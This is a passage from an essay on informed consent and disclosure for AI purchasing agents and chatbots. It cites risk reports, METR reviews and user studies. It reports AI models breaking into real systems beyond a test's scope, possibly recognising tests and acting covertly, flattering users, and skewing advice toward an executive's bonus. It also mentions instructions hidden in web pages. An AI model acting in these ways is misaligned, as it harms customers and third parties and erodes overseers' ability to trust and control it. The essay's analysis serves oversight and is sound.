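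The right to withdraw may be the hardest condition to meet. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, studied tests of new technology on streets, in homes and online, and concluded that researchers cannot uphold consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering this kind of testing. Mollen still wants ethical guidelines and independent oversight for such tests. If a flour mill's customers all switch to AI purchasing agents, the mill can withdraw from the experiment only by no longer selling to them.

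### What ethics boards leave out

An ethics board would be the natural body to ask about these wider effects. But the Common Rule instructs American boards to ignore the long-range effects of applying a study's findings (section 46.111(a)(2), reproduced by East Carolina University).

Suppose researchers want to test an AI tutor on 200 pupils. The board reviewing the study should consider whether the tutor might upset the pupils, teach them mistakes or leak their data, but not what would happen if the tutor did well and school districts then dismissed half their teachers. There is a good case for this limit, because a few professors and community members have no mandate to decide education policy, and a board that could reject a study because of how others might use the results could suppress findings it disliked. But the limit excludes the wider effects of AI, which are often the ones people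 worry about most.

In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the federal advisory committee SACHRP found that the regulations mostly do not address harm to people who are not enrolled in a study, and recommended that review boards identify such risks and try to minimize them. Its examples include a participant's sexual partner and neighbours exposed to pesticides. But the committee covered only living people and risks greater than those of daily life, so a change that makes millions of people slightly worse off, or that harms people born later, would still escape review.

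Most AI products never reach such a board, because companies usually release models to sell a service, not to do research that the Common Rule covers. Deleting the sentence about long-range effects would therefore change little for AI unless some other body reviewed the launches.

### The Reddit study and the A/B illusion

People object strongly when researchers experiment on them without asking. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* reports that the AI was three to six times as successful at persuasion as human users. The researchers had not told Reddit, the moderators or the participants about the experiment, and the AI had at times posed as a trauma therapist. People were outraged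 when they found out.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that researchers may sometimes go without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. As a member of an ethics committee, Hurst would have checked these conditions and also required the moderators' permission. She thought the false therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted that she might not have foreseen it, so even a committee with good rules may not know what an AI system will write.

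If the same team had founded a company and sold its persuasive chatbot to the public, no general rule would have required consent from everyone who might read the output. Similarly, the European Union's 2024 AI Act provides for informed consent in certain real-world tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market. Once a system is on sale, it requires users of some systems to inform the people affected, but not to ask for their consent.

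Michelle Meyer, an American bioethicist and lawyer, thinks people misjudge experiments. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Meyer discussed the anger at Facebook for altering the emotional tone of users' news feeds in a study. Companies routinely impose an untested feature on everybody, and few people complain. But if a company gives half its users version A and half version B to find out which is better, people feel treated as guinea pigs. Meyer called this the "A/B illusion". Users have no more choice when everybody gets the untested feature, and nobody learns whether it works.

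Later experiments support the psychological claim. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety steps, either on their badges or on a poster. Participants often objected to testing the two against each other, even when other participants approved of introducing either one everywhere without a test.

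Meyer's argument does not excuse the Zurich study, because it applies when people would accept both A and B, and the forum's users had not accepted an AI that pretended to be a therapist. But it does show that a product launch shouldn't escape scrutiny just because nobody calls it research. One could respond to the illusion by relaxing the rules for experiments or by requiring more of launches. Requiring more of launches is more convincing for AI systems with poorly known effects, because a launch exposes more people than a study does and usually has no comparison group that would help anyone notice harm. Requiring a signature from every affected person would bring back the veto, so the practical requirement is disclosure and monitoring.

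### What developers disclose now

AI companies already publish system cards for new models, which describe each model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the danger from their models is acceptably low. Customers agree to terms of use, which set out what they may do with the service and what the company will pay if something goes wrong.

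Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defends a series of claims about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company grades its claims in words. It considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", for example, and says that a catastrophe from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. It also lists what could be wrong with the argument:

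- The models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.
- They may recognize tests more often than the company thinks.
- Some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be hard to find.

This list is much more useful than the standard sentence about unforeseeable risks because it gives reasons for the uncertainty. The company also disclosed embarrassing episodes. The outline in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* includes one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. But the 186-page report covers only catastrophic risks from misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, so a firm can't learn from it how often a purchasing agent orders the wrong goods.

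A general description of a model's faults may not prepare people for what the model does. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults, but a customer who had read about them could still have been astonished by the break-ins, much as a parent may read a list of complications without realizing that their child could die of them.

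Honest disclosure would also put failure rates in context. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute asked the model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be between about 10% and 36%.

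Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a much larger search, of about 481 million records of its models' work. The search found four break-ins, all of which the company already knew about, and no others as serious. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed one of the four. But only about 2% of the 481 million records showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, so in most of them the model probably had no chance to break into anything. Neither 9 in 43 nor 4 in 481 million is the chance that a business customer's agent will exceed its instructions, so an honest disclosure has to describe the task, the safeguards and the opportunities for failure along with the rate.

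Terms of use are the documents customers agree to, but they are usually the least informative about risk. Companies typically use them to warn that output may be wrong, tell users to check it and limit their own liability. OpenAI's American terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Large business customers can often negotiate different terms.

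### How far could outside experts confirm that the risk was low?

A customer cannot check a developer's claims about misalignment and has to rely on experts. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

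Their review gave an informed second opinion on Anthropic's argument but did not independently test its models. They relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured.

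More access has not solved the problem. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, but readers had to trust METR for much of the case.

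According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff members nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that it can't veto the risk analysis they publish. Critics doubt that this is enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has close social ties to the AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Cotra, who works on such investigations, considers the companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own view (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

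The October review also suggests that a disclosure should explain why a risk is low. A first dose of a new drug may be safe only because it is tiny, so it doesn't show that the next dose will be safe. Likewise, if an AI system is safe mainly because it cannot yet do much harm, the model that replaces it may not be safe.

### A draft disclosure for a purchasing agent

Suppose a chain of 40 bakeries wants an AI agent to choose suppliers, negotiate prices and place about 500 orders a month. The company selling the agent has tested it on 2,000 of the chain's past orders. All the figures in this draft are invented.

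1. *Purpose.* The agent is meant to lower the total cost of supplies within rules set by the bakery. The seller earns a monthly fee and takes no money from suppliers. It uses the bakery's order records to improve its product unless the bakery refuses.
2. *Measured failure rates.* The agent chose the wrong product or quantity in 14 of the 2,000 test orders (0.7%). It rejected all 20 fraudulent offers in the test, but with so few offers its true failure rate could be as high as 14%.
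3. *Risks without probabilities.* The agent may reveal the highest price the bakery would pay, follow instructions that a dishonest seller has hidden in a web page, or do something outside its task. Nobody can reliably estimate how often these things will happen.
4. *What nobody knows.* No customer has used this version for more than four months. Nobody has tested it during a shortage, or in a market where most suppliers also use AI agents. It may behave differently in tests than in real use. It may cause harms that are not on this form.
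5. *Who else is affected.* The agent may overlook small suppliers that have no online catalogue. The bakery may need fewer buyers. If the agent orders a substitute ingredient, a customer with an allergy could be seriously hurt.
6. *What can be undone.* The bakery can cancel most orders within 24 hours. It may not recover a payment to a fraudster, and it cannot make a supplier forget a price or reverse an allergic reaction.
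7. *Stopping rules.* Ordering stops if spending exceeds the weekly budget by 5%, a supplier's bank details change, or the agent proposes a new ingredient. Separate software enforces these limits. The purchasing manager can stop the agent at any time.
8. *Changes to the model.* The seller gives 30 days' notice of a new model, repeats the tests and reports the results. The bakery may keep the old model for another 90 days or leave without a charge. The seller reports urgent security fixes on the day it makes them.
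9. *The option of not delegating.* The bakery can keep its present system, in which two buyers made 22 errors in the same 2,000 orders (1.1%). It can also let the agent suggest orders that a buyer must approve.

The error rates in items 2 and 9 let the bakery compare the agent fairly with its buyers, which most warnings about AI mistakes do not. At 500 orders a month, it should expect three or four wrong orders from the agent and five or six from the buyers. But a difference of eight errors in the test could easily be due to chance. The counts also don't measure severity, and one sack of almond flour labelled as wheat matters more than five late deliveries of sugar.

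An average also doesn't show whether errors cluster. An agent may misread the same label on every order until somebody notices, where a tired buyer may misread it once. The same model may be repeating the mistake for hundreds of other companies that week. The seller should therefore report whether the 14 errors had a common cause.

Item 4 follows the FDA's approach to unfinished cancer studies, described earlier, by naming the tests that nobody has done. It also gives numbers for the agent's experience where they exist, because people in experiments have generally trusted numerical ranges more than vague statements of doubt. The final sentence, about unlisted harms, would be almost useless without the three sentences before it.

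The stopping rules matter more than any of these warnings. The rule on new ingredients, for example, protects customers with allergies far better than a sign in the shop saying that an AI buys the flour. The stopping rules also must not depend on the agent's obedience. The British test showed that a model can go beyond its task, so a payment card that stops working at the limit is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to stay within budget.

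Changes to the model resemble new findings in a drug trial, except that they alter the product as well as what people know about it. With a new model, the failure rates in item 2 could suddenly stop applying. Unlike someone who has received a gene therapy, the bakery can still refuse the next order.

That freedom can disappear gradually. If the bakery dismisses both buyers, in two years nobody there may know which mill delivers on time or how to negotiate a contract. The bakery would then formally have the option in item 9 but be unable to use it, which is the lock-in that van de Poel's conditions are meant to prevent. The form should include an estimate of what it would cost to return to human buyers, and the bakery could keep one buyer's skills current by having that person place some of the orders.

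No single disclosure form can cover the effects of most companies delegating their purchasing to AI agents. Each bakery could receive an accurate disclosure, and thousands of small suppliers could still go out of business, or agents built on the same model could all rush to buy from the same mill during a shortage. These are the long-range effects that ethics boards ignore, and one seller has neither the data to describe them nor the authority to accept them for everyone. A public body would have to collect reports from many sellers and be able to slow the spread of such agents if it found harm.

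### Can anyone consent to an unpredictable system?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, would reject the draft for a more basic reason. He argues that people can't give informed consent to an advanced AI system that nobody can explain or predict, because they can't understand what they are agreeing to. On this view, developers are running an experiment on all of humanity that no disclosure could make ethical.

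In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy argued that nobody can predict exactly what a system more intelligent than humans will do. A person who could always predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent. The argument also applies to some extent to a narrower system. If the bakery's buyers could foresee every move of an agent that negotiates better than they do, they could negotiate just as well.

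But Yampolskiy accepts that predicting actions is different from predicting outcomes. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Likewise, the bakery needs to know what the agent is for, how much money it can spend, what else it can reach and how to stop it, but not what it will write to a flour mill. On the accounts of consent discussed earlier, a person can authorize something without foreseeing all its effects if they understand the essentials and know that it may have other effects. If all unpredictability ruled out consent, nobody could validly join a first-in-human trial or hire a new manager.

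Yampolskiy's objection is stronger where the limits might fail. Unlike a drug, an AI system may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, so even a long record of good test results can mislead. The bakery can consent to risking a week's budget if the bank enforces that limit, but it can't meaningfully consent to whatever an agent might do with unrestricted access to its accounts and computers, because it would have no idea what it could lose.

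He is right that no form would be adequate for a system that could escape all human control, but the problem is less its unpredictability than who bears the risk. Such a system would endanger billions of people who had not consented, even if it were perfectly predictable. The customer could not consent for them, just as the recipient of a pig organ cannot accept the risk of infection on a neighbour's behalf.

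### Does such a form only shift the blame to the user?

A cynic could read the draft as more elaborate terms of use. The seller lists everything that might go wrong, the bakery signs, and after the almond flour arrives the seller points to item 5. Detailed disclosure could even make the product less safe if the seller found it cheaper to describe a fault than to fix it.

Research ethics has long rejected this use of consent. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers remain responsible for participants even after they consent. Section 46.116(a)(6) of the Common Rule bars consent forms from making participants waive their legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence. In a business contract, by contrast, companies may agree to divide a loss between them. A large chain with lawyers can bargain over the terms, but a single bakery will probably have to accept the seller's.

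The nine-item draft is open to the charge because it explains what may go wrong without settling who pays. Van de Poel's conditions require a clear division of responsibility and compensation for irreversible harm, so the form needs a tenth item. It could make the seller pay for faults in the agent, failures of the stopping rules and harms neither side could have foreseen, up to a sum its insurance covers. The bakery would pay for losses caused by its own decisions, such as switching off the ingredient rule to save time. The seller should pay for the unforeseen harms because it can learn from all its customers and spread the cost among them, whereas each bakery sees only its own orders.

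The tenth item would bind only the two companies. A customer who has an allergic reaction has signed nothing and can still make a claim against the bakery. Air Canada faced a similar claim after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares in 2022. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

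## Do people who delegate to AI misjudge it as trial participants misjudge research?

A customer can read an honest disclosure and still misunderstand the service. The trial participant who could define random assignment did not think it applied to her. Similarly, a bakery owner might read an AI purchasing agent's error rate and still assume that the agent looks out for the business as a loyal employee would.

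The delegation misconception is a working label for errors of this kind, in which people who delegate to an AI service misjudge what it is for, how far it is tailored to their interests, or what delegating will lead to. Researchers have studied people's attachment to chatbots, their trust in AI companies and their supervision of agents, but none of these studies was designed to test whether the misconception exists. It is therefore a hypothesis, which their findings can only make more or less plausible.

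### Three possible errors

The table pairs each error with its counterpart in a trial, using the three groups of statements in the therapeutic misconception scale. The examples are invented.

| Error about | What a trial participant might say | What an AI user might say |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "The study exists to treat me." | "The company runs this only to help me." |
| Fit | "The doctors will choose the dose that suits me." | "It likes my plan, so the plan must be good for me." |
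| Results | "It works for about half the people who try it." | "It got last month's orders right, so I can stop checking." |

The error about purpose is probably rare in its crudest form. People who pay a monthly fee know that the company wants revenue, and that alone is no reason to distrust the service. The error matters if the company's other aims change what the service does, for example if the service keeps people talking longer than is good for them or the company uses their conversations to train new models.

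Some people seem to misjudge how well their data is protected. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews about using general chatbots for mental health. More than half of the interviewees raised privacy concerns, but most did not know precisely which regulations or security practices applied. Many took no precautions, and those who did were often less protected than they might have thought.

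The error about fit applies only partly to chatbot users. A trial participant who expects an individual dose is wrong because the protocol forbids it, but a chatbot user who expects an individual answer is partly right, because the answer depends on what they typed. The user would be mistaken to treat the chatbot's general behaviour, such as a warm tone or a habit of agreeing, as a judgement about what is good for them.

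People can overestimate or underestimate the results an AI agent will produce. One owner may trust an agent too much, while another may refuse to delegate a task the agent would do well.

### Therapy chatbots

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, applied the therapeutic misconception to AI, arguing that users of mental health chatbots may overestimate the support a chatbot can give and underestimate its limits. Their main example is a hypothetical patient, Jane, who has lost her job and can no longer easily afford therapy. Her therapist offers her a chatbot for $10 a month and explains that it will monitor her mood and support the therapy. Jane feels better at first. Then a stressful new job brings on suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot suggests exercises, gives her helpline numbers and alerts the therapist, who calls her. Jane is disappointed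 that the chatbot could not care for her properly.

The chatbot did roughly what the therapist had promised, so Jane must have expected something closer to a replacement. But Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon invented her, so the case can show how the mistake might arise but not how often it does. Her mistake is also mostly about what the chatbot can do, which in a trial would count as misestimation. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon come closer to the original therapeutic misconception when they suggest that a therapist might have other reasons for using a chatbot, such as monitoring more patients and earning more. If Jane did not realize this, she would also be wrong about the arrangement's purpose.

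They did find real marketing that could encourage such mistakes. The website of Woebot, a mental health app, said the app should not replace clinical care. But it also promised "individual support" and noted that traditional care is not always available when people need it, and a reader could easily remember the promise but not the disclaimer.

Later work has mostly repeated the claim or used it to interpret other findings. *TherapyProbe* (2026), a study of harmful patterns in simulated chatbot conversations, supports the claim with a citation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles. Of the 32 conceptual articles, only two mentioned the therapeutic misconception, while nine mentioned addiction and emotional dependence.

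In *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges*, Chan and Tse (2026) used the therapeutic misconception to interpret essays by 69 secondary school pupils in Hong Kong. The pupils tried a chatbot and then wrote about whether they would open up to an AI therapist. Eighteen fully supported the idea, 28 opposed it, and 16 would consider it only for trivial matters. The last two groups make up 64% of the pupils, more than one would expect if nearly everybody had the misconception. But these pupils were taking a course that covered the ethics and safety of AI, and their willingness to use a chatbot is weak evidence of what they think it is for.

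People who have had therapy also seem to limit what they use chatbots for. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in Britain who had mental health conditions and had used chatbots for support. The interviewees found chatbots useful for everyday worries and loneliness but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts, a judgement based partly on their earlier therapy. Someone who has never had therapy can't make that comparison, and may be more likely to use a chatbot instead.

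Heavy use is not good evidence of a misconception either. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a six-month study of 18 Americans who already used general chatbots for emotional support. Several could not afford therapy or had lost access to it. Many recognized the risks of dependence, one-sided agreement from the chatbot and lost privacy, but carried on because they had few alternatives. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) reported that how much people knew about the risks and how much they cared about them varied separately. One person said, "There's nothing I can do about it," and a better explanation of how chatbots work would not have given that person another option.

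However, most of the 18 had begun with ordinary tasks such as drafting emails and had drifted into discussing their feelings without deciding to. One could not remember how it started. Trial participants are asked at least once to make a decision, but people who drift into relying on a chatbot may never be. They could pass a test on its risks today without having considered them before they came to depend on it.

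### Trust in flattery and in companies

AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy could cause the error about fit, because a user who hears "that's a wonderful plan" may not know that the model praises most plans. Research cited by Vecchione and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic, especially when users revealed that they were vulnerable. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update after people complained that the model validated them too much, so at least some users could tell flattery from advice when there was enough flattery.

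Many Americans are also wary of AI and the companies that develop it. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, and LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. According to Anthropic (2026), 56% feared cognitive dependency, which suggests that many already worry about handing over too much of their thinking. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

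These figures are evidence against the idea that most people think AI companies are simply looking after them. But they measure trust and worry, and a person can distrust a company without knowing what it gains from their conversations. People can also distrust AI companies in general but strongly trust one product they know well, much as people who dislike the drug industry may still believe whatever their own doctor says.

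### What people do in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, using another AI model to rate each conversation from none to severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

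Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

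Some of the conversations look much like the error about fit. Users asked whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a confident verdict on someone it knew only from the conversation. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it because the words did not feel like theirs. Signs of such regrettable actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations (roughly 270 of the 1.5 million), and signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% (roughly 720). The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice do not always return to say so.

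In a separate set of conversations that users had left feedback on, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Perhaps the users mistook agreement for good advice, or perhaps they knew they were getting agreement and wanted it. People who leave feedback may also differ from those who don't.

The study is strong evidence that a small share of users defer to an AI in ways that could harm them. It is weaker evidence of a misconception, because the researchers could not ask users what they thought Claude was for or why they believed it agreed with them. Someone who tells a chatbot "you know better than me" about tax law may well be right. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself.

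### Approving too much

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested how well people supervise an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, oversaw 18 actions by the agent over a simulated day. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participants had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

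One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the others to the participant. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% |
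| AI model referred some actions | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yet people in all three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between the groups.

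This suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how much an agent does without being asked, although each person used only one system and had nothing to compare it with. It doesn't show that they misjudged the agent. Everyone in the third group who was asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight agreed, and many travellers would welcome such a call. 17 of 23 also approved a look through private messages, which is harder to explain that way. But no real messages were involved, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own accounts. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the third group, so the comparison was not fully random.

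### When the principal is an organization

An error about fit takes a different form at work, where the person instructing the agent may not be the one it is supposed to serve. For example, the bakery chain owns the purchasing agent, but the agent takes instructions from a purchasing manager, who may earn a bonus for low spending this quarter.

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether an AI model's advice depends on whom it reports to. Eight models recommended how much a fictional company should invest in projects such as research. In half of the runs, profits were on course to fall $30,000 short of the level that would earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus, so cutting the investment could secure the bonus. All the instructions told the model to be objective. They differed only in whom the model reported to and sent its recommendation to.

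When the bonus was at stake, models recommended deeper cuts, by 8.1 percentage points of the budget if they reported to the chief executive and by 4.3 points if they reported to an outside auditor. The 3.8-point difference is modest and could be due to chance, though the evidence for a difference was somewhat stronger when So and Imas compared the chief executive with the auditor and the board combined. The bonus had no detectable effect on a purchase that could not change the profit figure. In a follow-up with four of the models, the bonus had a larger effect if it went to the model's own supervisor than if it went to another executive.

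Only five of the eight models clearly favoured the chief executive, and several were small or already old when So and Imas tested them, so newer agents may behave differently. But a company should not assume that an agent it pays for serves the whole company. The bakery's owner could check by running the same order through the agent twice, once with the manager's bonus in the file and once without.

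### How delegation differs from a trial

The therapeutic misconception is a clear error because a trial has a protocol that can override the participant's interest. Many AI products have no such protocol. A company that sells a translation tool usually wants each translation to be as good as possible for the customer, so a customer who believes this is not confused. The comparison with a trial is much closer when, for example, a company gives some customers a weaker version as a test, or a shop instructs its AI assistant to recommend the shop's own brand.

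Users also get feedback. The bakery finds out within days if the agent has ordered the wrong flour, and can revise its opinion of the agent after every delivery. A patient can't tell whether a drug has begun to shrink a tumour, and usually takes part in a given trial only once. Feedback should therefore correct many of the users' errors about results that would persist in a trial.

But feedback does not always lead to accurate beliefs. People surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. If an agent drafts a message to an ex-partner or advises on a career, the user may get no clear feedback for years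 and never learns what would have happened otherwise.

Researchers can check what trial participants believe about a trial against its consent form. An AI product may have no comparable document, and even its developer may not know why it gave a particular answer. Researchers would have to establish the facts about each service before they could judge a user's belief about it to be false.

### Do people expect too little of AI?

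AI users as a group may expect too little, at least in the longer term, whereas phase I cancer patients tend to expect too much. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared American adults with staff at Anthropic. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) gives the sample sizes as 10,980 and 1,334, and reports that the two groups held similar views of what AI can already do. They differed sharply about how it will develop.

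| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% (workers only) | Over half |
| AI cuts the time for a task it suits to a quarter or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

Other experts also expect faster adoption than the public does. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), experts forecast that 30% of American adults will use an AI companion daily by 2040, while the public forecast 20%.

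Anthropic's employees see new models early, but they also chose to work there and gain if AI succeeds, so their forecasts can't be assumed to be correct. Their forecasts may also differ from the public's partly because of their jobs, since AI can do more of a programmer's work than a plumber's. Still, if the staff are even roughly right, most Americans underestimate how capable these systems will soon be.

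People who expect little of AI can still delegate too much, and they may misjudge where delegation leads as badly as people who trust AI too much today. For example, an owner who thinks an agent will never do more than fill in order forms has no reason to plan for a time when it could run the whole purchasing department.

### An AI that really is trying to help

The hardest case for the hypothesis is an intent-aligned agent. Suppose the bakery's purchasing agent really tries, in whatever sense an AI system can, to do what the owner wants. An owner who believes it does so is correct, and therefore makes no error about fit. Good intentions don't guarantee good results, but a competent agent might still do every task well.

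The owner could still be wrong about where a long series of well-done tasks leads. In January a buyer checks every order. By June the buyer has found almost no mistakes and checks one in ten. The next year the buyer leaves, and the owner sees no need for a replacement. Each step is sensible given the one before, but nobody decided that the bakery should depend on the agent. Intent alignment may make this more likely, because an agent that deserves trust gives people fewer reasons to check it.

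People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The bakery's staff can safely forget how to fill in an order form. It would be much worse if none of them could judge flour or prices, because then they couldn't tell whether the agent was still serving the bakery well.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call a similar pattern "failure by success". Early efficiency gains encourage a government to delegate more, while obscuring that its decisions are becoming harder to understand, reverse or challenge. In a survey experiment in Britain, they described the use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. When the descriptions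 drew attention to the hidden problems, trust and sense of control both fell sharply. People can evidently see this danger when it is pointed out, and to some extent even when it isn't. But they were judging a government's delegation, and may be less alert to the danger in their own.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to whole societies. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where they have no formal say, because they can strike, leave or stop buying. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. A loss of influence in one area can spread to others, for example if companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape the law. Competition puts any company or country that holds back at a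 disadvantage. All of this can happen even if every AI system obeys its principal.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen even if every agent serves its principal well. Twenty bakery chains buy from the same small mills. An agent can save each chain $10,000 a year by switching it to another supplier, but every chain that switches makes it harder for the mills to survive, which costs each of the 20 chains $1,000 a year. A chain that switches therefore gains $9,000, whatever the others do. If all 20 switch, each saves $10,000 and loses $20,000. An intent-aligned agent that considered only its own principal's interests would correctly recommend switching, and every owner would end up $10,000 worse off.

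An owner who expected to gain $9,000 was mistaken about results. But the owners could also have foreseen the loss and switched anyway, because holding out alone would have cost each of them another $9,000. Gradual disempowerment can therefore happen without a misconception, and correcting one might not prevent it. Perhaps the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that intent-aligned agents could help by warning their owners and negotiating a joint limit, though somebody would still have to enforce the limit against a chain that broke it.

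Their argument is a forecast that depends on AI replacing people in most important roles. If companies and governments still need people for something essential, people will keep some of their influence. Sharma and colleagues expect an intermediate stage in which teams of people and AI compete with people working alone. If the teams win through efficiency, but the people in them have stopped applying their own values, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still appear to be in charge.

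### How to test the hypothesis

Researchers could adapt the therapeutic misconception scale to a particular AI service using the ten statements proposed below. They would score the answers as in the original, reversing the scores for statements where disagreement is the mistake.

| Group | Statement | Mistaken answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The company runs this service only to help its users. | Agree |
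| Purpose | What I type may help the company build other products. | Disagree |
| Purpose | The company does better if I go on using the service. | Disagree |
| Fit | If the AI praises my plan, it has judged that the plan is good for me. | Agree |
| Fit | Someone at the company has checked that the AI's advice suits my situation. | Agree |
| Fit | The AI would praise many other people's plans in much the same way. | Disagree |
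| Results | Once the AI has done a task well for a month, it no longer needs checking. | Agree |
| Results | A new version may do worse at a task that the old one did well. | Disagree |
| Results | After two years of delegating a task, I will still do it as well as I do now. | Agree |
| Results | Delegating could be good for me but leave me worse off if everyone did it. | Disagree |

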